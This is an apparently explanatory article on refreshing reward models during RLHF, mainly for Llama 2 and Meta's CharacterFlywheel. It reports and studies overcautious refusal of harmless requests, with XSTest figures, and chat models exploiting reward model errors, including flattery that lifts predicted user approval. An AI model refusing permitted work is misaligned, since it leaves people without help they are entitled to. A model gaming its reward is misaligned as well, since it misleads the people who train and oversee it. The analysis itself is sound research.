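Meta used only the 70-billion-parameter model for rejection sampling, then trained the smaller chat models on the selected answers. This passes on some of the larger model's ability, but also any mistakes in the selection. Touvron and colleagues left the study of these effects to future work.

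When Meta added PPO after RLHF-V4, it ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced, then drew new answers from the result.

PPO depends more on an up-to-date reward model than rejection sampling does, because its answers come from a policy that changes with every update. In rejection sampling, all the answers come from a chat model that exists before training starts, so annotators can compare its answers in advance. Meta's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations with 512 answers in each, so the reward model scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers per run without any new human judgements. At about 330 seconds per iteration, a run on the largest model would take 18 to 37 hours, so a reward model could become outdated well within a week.

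Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop each run, which guards against a policy that does well only on its training prompts. But if the same reward model scored the held-out answers, this check wouldn't expose a policy that exploits that model. Touvron and colleagues don't specify how they scored those answers.

### Joining the two scores

PPO needs a single reward for each answer, but Meta had a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. It tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers and combined the scores with this rule:

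combined score = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt or the safety score is below 0.15

combined score = helpfulness score, in all other cases

Touvron and colleagues present an explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes as an example of an unsafe answer. It has a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. If the prompt were tagged, the combined score would be the safety score. Without the tag, it would be the helpfulness score, because 0.21 is above the cut-off, and the policy would get almost the highest possible score for this answer.

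On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the cut-off of 0.15 were unsafe (the precision), but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low (the recall). Meta had to rely on the tags to catch the rest. A higher cut-off would catch more unsafe answers but also more safe ones.

The precision would probably be lower on everyday prompts. If the test set had the same share of unsafe answers as Meta's safety data as a whole (about 44%), about 5% of its safe answers fell below the cut-off. If only one answer in 100 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten of the answers below the cut-off would be safe. Safe answers to everyday prompts may rarely score that low, but a developer would have to measure this on such prompts.

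Meta then turned the combined score into a reward:

reward = whiten(logit(combined score)) − β × KL(policy ‖ original policy)

The logit function reverses the logistic function, so it turns a number between 0 and 1 back into a raw score. Whitening normally means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues found that whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01 for the two smaller chat models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If whitening gives the scores a standard deviation of one, a reward one standard deviation higher would offset the penalty on 100 nats of KL divergence in the smaller models and 200 in the larger ones.

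Whitening also helps after a refresh because it cancels any change in the spread of the scores, which would otherwise alter the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

#### Why the cut-off needs rechecking

Whitening can't stop a shift in safety scores from changing which answers fall below the cut-off, because the rule applies the cut-off first. If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.98 and a safety score of 0.16, its reward before whitening is 3.9. If the safety score is 0.14 instead, the reward is −1.8. A refresh that lowered the safety score by 0.02 would therefore turn a strong reward into a penalty, even if human judgments of the answer hadn't changed.

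Such a change is possible because the ranking loss doesn't determine the level of the scores. Meta's auxiliary safety loss constrains the level somewhat, but around 0.5, not 0.15. Adding that loss moved many more unsafe answers below 0.5 but hardly changed ranking accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

Rechecking the cut-off takes little work. The developer scores held-out answers that already have safety labels, recalculates precision and recall, and moves the cut-off if either has changed. The held-out answers should include some from the newest chat model, whose unsafe answers may look different from older ones. Touvron and colleagues give one pair of precision and recall figures for the cut-off and don't say whether Meta recalculated them for each version of the reward model.

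Even with a well-chosen cut-off, the combined score jumps suddenly where the two reward models give conflicting scores. Interconnects admired the use of two models but thought Meta's way of combining them needed more work for such cases.

### Judging a chat model with the scores that trained it

At each stage from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, Meta trained several candidate chat models. It first compared them using scores from the latest reward models, which was faster and cheaper than asking people, and later ran human evaluations of the major versions.

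Choosing among candidate models with the same reward model used to train them is circular. If one candidate gives better answers but another has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, the second may score higher. Trying more candidates makes this more likely, because each one is another chance to find an error. A reward model refreshed after the candidates had finished training would be more reliable for comparing them, particularly if its new preference data included their answers.

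Meta first checked the reward models' scores against human ratings. Three annotators rated each answer in a set of helpfulness and safety tests on a seven-point scale, and the average reward model score rose with the rating. But the average can rise this way even if the reward model badly overrates a small group of answers, and training pushes the policy toward those answers. The check would be most informative on answers from a policy at the end of a PPO run, but Touvron and colleagues don't specify which policy generated the answers they used.

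#### A second reward model and GPT-4

As a second check, Meta used a more general reward model that it had trained on open-source comparisons. This model shared some training data with the main reward models, and it may also have been inaccurate.

Meta didn't publish the general model's accuracy, but it tested two public reward models on its own comparisons. Open Assistant's model was right 53.8% of the time on helpfulness and 53.4% on safety, while SteamSHP-XL was right 52.8% and 43.8% of the time. If people preferred a new chat model's answers in 60% of pairs, a judge that was right 54% of the time, with random errors, would score the new model higher in only 50.8% of pairs. With 1,000 prompts the margin of error is about three points, so a large improvement, or an equally large decline, could go unnoticed.

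Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both safety and helpfulness after RLHF-V3. For a more neutral comparison, Meta used GPT-4 to choose between the two models' answers to 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, swapping the order of the answers at random. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

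GPT-4 had agreed with Meta's annotators on only about 58% of comparisons. If its errors were random and equally common in this comparison, its win rate for Llama 2-Chat couldn't exceed about 58%, even if people preferred Llama 2-Chat every time. So either the two companies' models were easier to tell apart than two versions of Llama 2-Chat, or GPT-4 had consistent preferences of its own. Only human judgements of the same answers could show which explanation was right.

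#### Human evaluation

Human evaluation is the check that depends least on the reward model. Three people compared each pair of answers to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. The largest Llama 2-Chat model beat ChatGPT on 36% of the prompts, tied on 31.5% and lost on 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won 52.6%, well below its win rate when GPT-4 was the judge, although that comparison used different prompts.

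The result depended on the set-up. Both models had received the same system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. When Meta removed it for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, a larger change than its original lead of 3.5 points. The test included no coding prompts, and the raters judged only the last answer in each conversation.

These comparisons measure how good the finished model was, but they don't show whether real quality had peaked earlier in training. Meta could have checked by having people rate answers from several points in one PPO run and plotting the ratings beside the reward model's scores, but it published no such plot. Gao and colleagues made a similar one, using a gold model's scores in place of human ratings.

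Touvron and colleagues report that they had not seen the scores diverge from human preferences, and they hypothesise that repeated updates may have helped. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues make that plausible, although some over-optimisation remained after four rounds. Meta couldn't test the idea because it had no comparison run without refreshes.

### Over-optimisation despite regular refreshes

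Regular refreshes weren't enough in one case from Meta's later work on social chat models. Version 12 of the chat model in *CharacterFlywheel*, which came out on November 25, 2024, during the series of reward model refreshes described earlier, was a failure. The paper doesn't specify which reward model was used to train it.

Meta compared version 12 with the previous version by giving both the same prompts and counting how often the reward model scored the new answer higher. This reward model win rate was 70.7% on prompts from real users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The reward model had predicted a large improvement, but in a seven-day trial engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in depth runs from 0.2% to 5.6%, so the harm may have been slight.

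*CharacterFlywheel* explains that reinforcement learning pushed the policy into areas where the reward model was unreliable, and that the policy overfitted to the kind of user traffic on which the reward model had trained. A second reward model did not reveal the problem. It compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one separately, but it had trained on the same preference data. It gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user prompts. The problem showed more clearly on the internal prompts. A second reward model is therefore of limited use if it is trained on the same data and applied to the same prompts as the first.

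Stale preference data may not have been the only cause of version 12's failure. Meta had also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up. It found that users often give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a policy could raise the predicted score by flattering people. *CharacterFlywheel* cites such biases and the failure of version 12 as reasons not to use these predictions directly in reinforcement learning, which suggests that Meta may have trained version 12 on them.

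Meta then decided that the reward model win rate should stay below 65%, ideally at about 60%. The table compares every version after the public launch with the model it was meant to replace.

| Version | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
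| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

These results support the limit only weakly. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user prompts and brought large gains. *CharacterFlywheel* claims that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but it reports 68.1% for version 14. A high win rate can come from over-optimisation or from real improvement, so a strict limit would sometimes reject a good model.

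The difference between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than six for every other version. One failure is too few to set a reliable threshold for this measure either, but a large difference is a good reason to ask people to compare the models before releasing the new one.

### Choosing fresh prompts

A reward model can score only the answers generated from the prompts, so the prompts need refreshing as well. *CharacterFlywheel* tested recent prompts against older ones and found that the recent ones increased engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, but it gives no confidence intervals for this test. In its trials of versions 8 to 15, the margins of error were at most about 4.5 points for depth and 2.4 for breadth. If the margins were similar in this test, the gain in depth is probably real,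 but the gain in breadth could be due to chance.

Meta also wanted prompts that were difficult for the current chat model. Picking those with the lowest average scores worked badly, because scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale. Long conversations got lower scores whatever their difficulty, and the method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Meta instead had the chat model answer each prompt several times and chose the prompts where the scores varied most. This avoids comparing scores across prompts. It could still favour prompts that the reward model scores erratically, so people should check a sample of the chosen prompts.

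The breadth and depth measures track engagement, not whether users are better off. People may send more messages because they enjoy a conversation, but also because the model misunderstood them or because they find it hard to stop. The depth measure can also mislead because it averages only over people who used the product. Suppose 50 people send 10 messages each and another 50 send 100 each, for an average of 55. If half of the first group leave, the average rises to 70, although nobody is sending more. The breadth measure would show that people had left, so it helps to read the two together.

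### Refusals of harmless requests

Some faults don't come from the reward model, so refreshing it can't fix them. In one *CharacterFlywheel* experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis in the chat model's answers still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they began cleaning the prompts as well.

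Llama 2-Chat's refusals of harmless requests are harder to explain because they have several plausible causes. Soon after the release, Interconnects described users getting refusals when they asked how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a process (stop a computer program).

Meta had measured the problem before release. It trained a classifier to detect refusals and used it to check the responses of chat models trained with different amounts of safety data. On the helpfulness test set, the rate of false refusals rose from 0.006% to about 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. On these, the rate ranged from 15% to 27% and rose with the amount of safety data.

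The average helpfulness score stayed the same throughout this experiment. Eight refusals among roughly 16,000 prompts are too few to noticeably change an average, so the fault wasn't visible in Meta's reward model scores, although users found it within days.

#### Independent tests

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. They tested the largest Llama 2-Chat model and read every answer themselves. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with helping.

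| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The same caution kept Llama 2-Chat from fully complying with any of 200 unsafe prompts, with or without the system prompt, while the Mistral model fully complied with 64% of them. GPT-4 refused nearly all the unsafe prompts but answered most of the safe ones, so a model can avoid unsafe answers without refusing as many safe prompts as Llama 2-Chat did.

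These rates and Meta's 27% don't measure how often ordinary users met a refusal, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause one. Refusals may also affect some groups of users more than others. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Llama models on non-toxic prompts and found that safety measures reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others.

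#### Was the reward model to blame?

The system prompt caused a large share of the refusals in *XSTest*. Removing it cut full refusals from 38% to 14% without changing the chat model's parameters or involving a reward model. Meta dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism.

Interconnects pointed to over-optimisation against imperfect reward models as a cause of the remaining refusals. A safety reward model could well score refusals highly, but Meta's helpfulness reward model gave the published examples very low scores.

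In one example, the prompt asked the chat model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. A model trained with half of the safety data played along, while one trained with all of it refused to discuss pizza in a professional setting. The table applies Meta's rule to both answers.

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Combined score, no tag | Combined score, tagged |
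|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays along | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Refuses | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

The prompt came from Meta's helpfulness data, so it probably had no safety tag. In that case, the combined score was right and the refusal must have had another cause. If it did have a tag, the rule would have rewarded the refusal. This is more likely to happen with a prompt such as "What does sex in a pan taste like?", which is about a dessert. A refusal to that prompt scored 0.92 for safety, while a willing but wrong answer scored 0.53.

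The chat model's own training data may also cause false refusals. Meta tested different amounts of safety data by fine-tuning the base model on about 900,000 helpfulness samples and up to 100,000 safety samples. It followed its recipe for supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned by imitating the samples rather than by maximising a reward. More safety data still led to more false refusals. The reward models may have helped select the samples, but over-optimisation in PPO isn't needed to explain these refusals.

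Meta also used context distillation. It instructed the chat model to be safe and responsible, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the instruction. Touvron and colleagues found that this could produce vague answers and false refusals, so they used it only on adversarial prompts where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher than the original. If the safety reward model overrated refusals, some needless ones would still have passed this check.

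Röttger and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to react to particular words. If "kill" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, the model may refuse any prompt that contains the word. They couldn't confirm this without Meta's training data, but it fits how Meta collected its comparisons, since the safety annotators tried to write prompts that would draw out bad answers.

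The published evidence is therefore not enough to attribute the refusals to the reward model. Meta could investigate by writing a good answer to each borderline prompt and comparing its combined score with the refusal's. If the refusal scores higher, the problem is in the reward models or the tags. Otherwise, it is elsewhere in the training or in the system prompt.

If the reward model is at fault, a refresh helps only if the new comparisons cover the problem. Another week of comparisons on dangerous prompts wouldn't teach it that a question about killing a computer process is harmless. Annotators would have to write harmless prompts that look dangerous and choose the helpful answers. In *CharacterFlywheel*, annotators flagged false refusals in every round. The false refusal rate on internal prompts peaked at 29.0% in version 5 and had fallen to 14.6% by version 15.

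Meta's later general models also refuse fewer harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 4.22% of harmless requests on XSTest. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 refused 5.4% of 340 safe prompts in a newer test. The models and counting methods differ too much to show how much of the improvement came from better reward models.

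## Deciding how often to refresh and what can replace new labels

A developer can choose different intervals for collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and training a new policy. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches but numbered only five policies. A retrained reward model doesn't change the chat model until the developer uses it to train a policy, so retraining it more often than the policy mainly helps with evaluation. Retraining too seldom is riskier, because if a developer trains two policies in a row against the same reward model, the second run begins with answers that the reward model may already judge inaccurately.

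### Intervals at different developers

Anthropic reported in 2022 that it updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. Wolf and colleagues say that project was the first to use repeated refreshes in RLHF. They explain that Anthropic wanted to fix its reward models' unreliability at high scores, where the models had too little data.

For Llama 3, Meta worked in six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. Its social chat models followed a slower schedule in *CharacterFlywheel*, with eight policies released between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. Each policy's seven-day trial alone would have filled a weekly cycle.

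| Project | New comparisons | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Continuing | About weekly | About weekly |
| Llama 2 | Weekly, 14 batches | Trained on the growing weekly data | Five numbered versions |
| Llama 3 | Every round | Every round | Six rounds |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Batches 25 to 41 days apart | One per batch | About monthly |

These schedules reflect what each team could manage, so they don't show which interval works best. Ackermann and colleagues compared intervals directly, although they retrained the reward model on reweighted old comparisons instead of new ones. For a 1-billion-parameter policy that wrote summaries, retraining after every 100,000 answers worked better than after every 50,000 or 25,000, and retraining after every 10,000 did much worse.

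They suspect that the cause was PPO's value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will get. They reset it with every new reward model, and its predictions were then poor for roughly the first 20,000 answers. With very frequent refreshes, much of the training would therefore rely on bad predictions. A shorter interval helped early on, so it might suit a project that can only do a short run. Meta's PPO runs used 100,000 to 200,000 answers each, close to the best interval in this experiment, but the models and tasks are too different to apply that interval to Meta's runs.

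### What a shorter interval costs

Lambert's figure of about $8 million for the Llama 2 comparisons is an outside estimate, published on Interconnects within days of the release. He first suggested about $20 million, then corrected a mistake in how he had counted prompts and conversation turns. He estimated that the whole project cost $20 million to $45 million, so the comparisons would account for 18% to 40% of the total.

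At that average price, the first weekly batch would have cost about $31,000 and the last about $1.4 million.

Refreshing the reward model more often doesn't necessarily require more labels. A team that buys 25,000 comparisons a week pays the same for them whether it retrains weekly or monthly. Labeling costs rise only if each refresh needs a minimum number of new comparisons and the team has to hire more annotators to reach it.

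Retraining the reward model also takes computing time, but usually much less than training the policy. On eight A100 processors, Ackermann and colleagues needed 42 minutes to train a reward model and 507 minutes for a full PPO run. Retraining the reward model twice during the run, including the extra calculations for their method, raised the total by 19%, from 549 minutes to 653.

Delay may matter more than either cost. Annotators can't compare a new policy's answers until that policy exists. They can compare one policy's answers while the developer trains the next, which saves time but leaves the comparisons one version behind.

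### Deciding from a small sample

Before paying for labels, a developer can measure how far the policy has moved since the last refresh by computing the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the responses in the newest comparisons. If the current policy makes each token in its own 100-token answers 5% more likely on average than the earlier policy did, the divergence is about 4.9 nats.

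No single limit on divergence suits every project, because a harmless change in style can move a policy further than learning one phrase that the reward model overrates. But a developer who records the divergence and the accuracy gap at each refresh will gradually learn how much divergence is a reason to worry.

Another warning sign that needs no labels is a shrinking spread in the differences between answers' scores. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the differences varied less as PPO continued. Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart. The answers may also have become more equal in quality, so this sign is a reason to collect human judgments but doesn't prove that the reward model is stale.

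Suppose a reward model was right on 66% of held-out pairs from the last batch it trained on. The developer has since trained a new policy and buys 1,000 comparisons of its answers at $6 each. The reward model is right on 62% of these. The standard error of that figure is about 1.5 percentage points:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or three points. If the earlier figure also came from 1,000 pairs, its margin is similar, and the margin for the difference between the two is about 4.2 points. The four-point fall could therefore be due to chance, and even a real fall might only mean that the new batch has more near ties.

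To measure the accuracy gap, the developer buys another 4,000 comparisons for $24,000, adds them to the training data and trains a trial reward model. On the 1,000 test pairs, the trial model alone is right on 130 and the old model alone is right on 90, a gap of four points. Because both models judged the same pairs, the margin of error is 2.9 points, so the true gap is probably between about one and seven points.

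The developer had decided in advance that a gap of two points would justify buying a full batch of 100,000 comparisons for $600,000. The trial model is probably already better than the old one, but the range still includes gaps smaller than two points. Another 3,000 test comparisons would cost $18,000, or 3% of the price of the batch, and cut the margin of error to about 1.5 points. If the gap stayed near four points, the developer could then buy the batch with some confidence.

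The trial may understate what a full batch would achieve, because 4,000 comparisons are a tiny part of a training set that may hold hundreds of thousands. A test on 1,000 pairs, with the same amount of disagreement between the models, would also fail to clearly show a real gap of two points about three times in four.

Frequent testing, by contrast, makes false alarms more likely. Even if the two models were always equally accurate, each test would have about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to favour the new one. Over 14 weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30%.

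### Reweighting old comparisons

Human labels may arrive too late to help during a PPO run that lasts only a day or two. Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains the reward model without any. It gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. The ranking loss for each comparison is multiplied by

weight = [π_new(chosen | x) × π_new(rejected | x)] / [π_old(chosen | x) × π_old(rejected | x)]

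where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new policies give to an answer to prompt x.

For example, suppose the chosen answer's probability has risen from 1% to 3% and the rejected answer's has fallen from 2% to 1%. The weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In another comparison, the chosen answer's probability has fallen from 4% to 1% and the rejected answer's from 1% to 0.4%, so the weight is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The first comparison counts 15 times as much as the second.

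The formula assumes that people would judge a pair of answers the same way whichever policy wrote it. If that is true and there are unlimited old comparisons, the reweighted loss leads to the best reward model settings for the new policy's answers. Ordinary retraining on old data can't guarantee this.

With limited data, large weights make the result unreliable. One term in Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest possible weight and N is the number of comparisons. If W rises from 1 to 100, it takes 10,000 times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

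Real answers easily produce such large weights because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each token in two 100-token answers 5% more likely, the weight for that pair is about 17,000. A few comparisons could then dominate the training.

Ackermann and colleagues avoided this by raising the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. They describe this as roughly averaging the ratio over the tokens, but averaging over their 106-token answers would take a power of about 0.005 to 0.01. At 0.001, the correction is so weak that a comparison's weight halves only if the new policy makes the pair of answers about 10³⁰¹ times less likely.

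The method still improved the policy. A larger reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, scored the 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. These are averages over three random seeds. On chatbot prompts, the win rate for a policy of the same size rose less, from 21.3% to 24.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

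After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which let the policy move further. A separate test with one seed suggests that much of the gain came from this change.

| Training method | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a newer reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
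| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference for the penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, with no change to the reward model. Weakening the penalty also helped PPO, but less than the full method did. Changing the reference is risky if the reward model hasn't really improved, because it lets the policy move further from the answers in the labelled data.

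Reweighting fails when the new answers are unlike any labelled ones. If the old policy never answered with a table and the new one always does, there are no comparisons of tables to give more weight to. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ won't appear in any real dataset, even though a language model gives every possible answer some probability and enough old data would, in theory, include it.

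The method also needs the old policy's probability for every labelled answer. Meta could have calculated these probabilities for its own comparisons if it had kept each chat model and its sampling settings. Doing so would have been much harder for the 1.5 million open-source comparisons, whose answers came from other models and from people.

### Learning from unlabelled answers

A developer can always generate more answers from the current policy, even without anyone to compare them. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) describe a method called DIAL that can use these answers. It combines labelled comparisons from one source with unlabelled answers from another.

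DIAL adds two outputs to a language model. One gives the reward and learns from the labelled comparisons with the usual ranking loss. The other, the critic, learns to use the model's internal representations of the answers to tell the two sets apart. The model then adjusts those representations to make this harder. If training succeeds, the reward output has to rely on features that both sets share.

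The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that, under their assumptions, the error on unlabelled answers is at most the error on labelled ones plus K/2 times this distance, where K limits how quickly the reward can change as the answer changes. DIAL is designed to reduce both terms.

The DIAL experiments covered changes of language, writing style and task, but not a policy that was changing during training, so its use for refreshing a reward model remains untested. DIAL worked best when the underlying preferences stayed the same, as in translation, which changes the words of an answer but mostly not its quality. For legal advice translated from English into Korean, accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, almost the 69% that a reward model achieved with Korean labels.

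The result was much weaker when the task changed. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model on short arguments and used it to score long student essays. DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.516 to 0.577, only about 18% of the way to the 0.857 achieved by training on labelled essays.

An improving policy could also cause problems for DIAL. Suppose 30% of the old answers were good and 70% of the new ones are. If DIAL makes the two sets look alike, it has to represent some good new answers like bad old ones. If the new policy has started inventing references, and old answers with references were usually accurate, DIAL could also remove the difference that the reward model needs to detect this fault.

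*MetaRM* instead uses unlabelled answers from the current policy to adjust the reward model temporarily at each step, so that its scores for those answers are more spread out. It then calculates the ranking loss on the original comparisons with the adjusted model, and uses that loss to update the unadjusted model. This gives more influence to the old comparisons that help to separate the new answers.

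Dou and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In human evaluations of helpfulness, the policy beat the supervised model 44% of the time after one round, 69% after three and 65% after four, while its loss rate fell from 17% to 2% and then rose to 12%. On summaries, its win rate peaked at 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth. The method kept old labels useful for a few more rounds, but the gains didn't continue.

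A developer can test any of these methods on the same 1,000 fresh comparisons used to measure staleness. If the adapted reward model does no better on them than the old one, the method can't replace new labels.

### Evaluators that change during training

Some newer systems update the evaluator while the policy trains. Moonshot AI did this for its Kimi K2 model, which acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a report. Moonshot says the critic keeps learning from the latest policy's answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. This provides fresh, reliable labels without annotators, but it helps with reports only if getting better at judging mathematics also makes the critic better at judging reports.

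Other systems use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. A fixed rubric can be too strict early in training, when every answer fails, and too easy later, when every answer passes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that updating the rubrics once per pass through the data is too slow, and updates them during individual training steps. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer according to how informative the rewards are, rather than on a fixed schedule. For example, the policy has nothing to learn from a prompt if every answer to it gets the same score.

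*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat, tests whether an updated evaluator trains a better policy. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a second model reads them and writes yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5. A fixed third model applies the criteria. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

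The researchers reward the second model for criteria that some answers meet and others don't. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v(1 − v), so a criterion that half of them meet gets 0.25 and one that all of them meet gets nothing. This reward can't show which answers are better, because it would be the same if every yes-or-no judgment were reversed. The researchers therefore also train the model to agree with an existing dataset of ranked answers.

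The evaluator's average accuracy on six tests was 58.1% with both parts, 56.9% without the ranked answers, and 52.7% without the reward for separation. The ranked answers made surprisingly little difference, given that only they indicate which answers are better. The way accuracy was measured may partly explain this. The untrained evaluator scored only 36.4% on one test with two answers per question, which suggests that ties counted as errors. If so, separating answers would raise accuracy partly by avoiding ties.

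To test the effect of a stale evaluator, the researchers first updated the evaluator and the policy once each, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model. They then trained the new policy further with either the existing evaluator or one updated on the new policy's answers. The updated evaluator produced larger gains on all four tests of open-ended writing. Continuing to train the evaluator on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse, so the benefit didn't come only from additional training. But language models judged the results, so these tests don't measure how much people would have preferred the new policy.

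WeChat now uses a model trained this way to answer search queries. In a trial, it increased searches, time spent and positive reactions over the previous model, but the company withheld the figures. The trial compared two complete models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of updating the evaluator. The researchers also recommend refreshing the ranked answers as the product's goals change, because those goals can't be learned from the current policy's unlabelled answers.

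## What the published account leaves out

Touvron and colleagues describe closely what goes into a refresh, but give few details of any particular one. For anyone who wants to repeat Meta's refreshes, they report the size of every weekly batch of preference data, but not which batches went into which reward model.

Meta still disclosed a great deal by the standards of 2023. The Llama 2 paper notes that other companies' methods for tuning chat models are often hard to examine or reproduce. It gives reward model accuracy at four strengths of preference, the effect of each change to the ranking loss, and most of the PPO settings. It also reports problems, such as RLHF-V3's trouble with rhymes. Thomas Scialom told Latent Space that when Meta started, no company with a comparable chat model had published such details.

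The table lists what is missing from their account of fine-tuning, preference data and annotation.

| Missing information | What a reader can infer | Conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reward model versions | More than one of each kind, and at most 14 if Meta retrained no more than once per batch | How often Meta refreshed |
| Batches used for each version | Later versions probably had more data | Whether gains came from newer answers or from more data |
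| Reward model used for each of RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 | The best one available at the time | How stale each reward model was when Meta used it |
| Starting point of each refresh | Probably a chat model checkpoint | Whether errors passed from one reward model to the next |
| Reason for each refresh | The arrival of new comparisons | When another developer should refresh |
| Accuracy of old versions on new batches | Nothing direct | How fast accuracy fell |
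| Accuracy by batch | Only the pooled average | How well the final reward models judged the newest answers |
| Agreement on the training comparisons | Higher when the answers clearly differed | How much room the reward models had to improve |
| A run without a refresh | Nothing direct | Whether refreshing improved the chat model |
| Helpfulness and safety comparisons in each batch | Only the combined size | Whether both reward models got enough fresh data |
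| Dates of changes to guidelines and annotators | Both changed during the project | Whether old and new labels follow the same standard |
| Rejected data mixtures | Meta tried several | Whether the choice of mixture matters much |

### Matching reward models to chat models

The paper contains a few clues to how many reward models Meta trained. To chart accuracy against the amount of data, Meta had to train reward models on the data collected up to different weeks. It may have retrained every week, or it may have trained the whole series at the end, just for the chart.

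Touvron and colleagues explain that more comparisons allowed Meta to train better reward models, which in turn led it to train new versions of the chat model. They don't specify a minimum number of comparisons or a drop in accuracy that would prompt a refresh.

Meta also describes using the "best" reward model available, which may not always have been the newest. If Meta chose by accuracy on its pooled test sets, it could have kept an older reward model that did well on old batches of preference data but badly on the latest one.

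Without this history, readers can't tell how accurate the earlier reward models were. The published 63.2% accuracy on helpfulness is for the final helpfulness reward model. A reward model trained after week 10 would have had only 45% of Meta's eventual comparisons to learn from, so it was probably less accurate. The figure may not apply to the reward model used for RLHF-V5 either, because Meta may have finished its final reward models after that run.

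Meta made other changes while it was refreshing the reward models. After RLHF-V3, it added Ghost Attention, a training method that helps a chat model keep following an instruction given at the start of a conversation. In Meta's test, the model without Ghost Attention got details such as its assigned hobby right only 10% of the time by turn 4 and never by turn 6, while the model with it got them right every time, up to turn 20. From RLHF-V4, Meta also selected training answers from all earlier versions, and after RLHF-V4 it added PPO. An improvement between RLHF-V3 and RLHF-V5 could have come from any of these changes.

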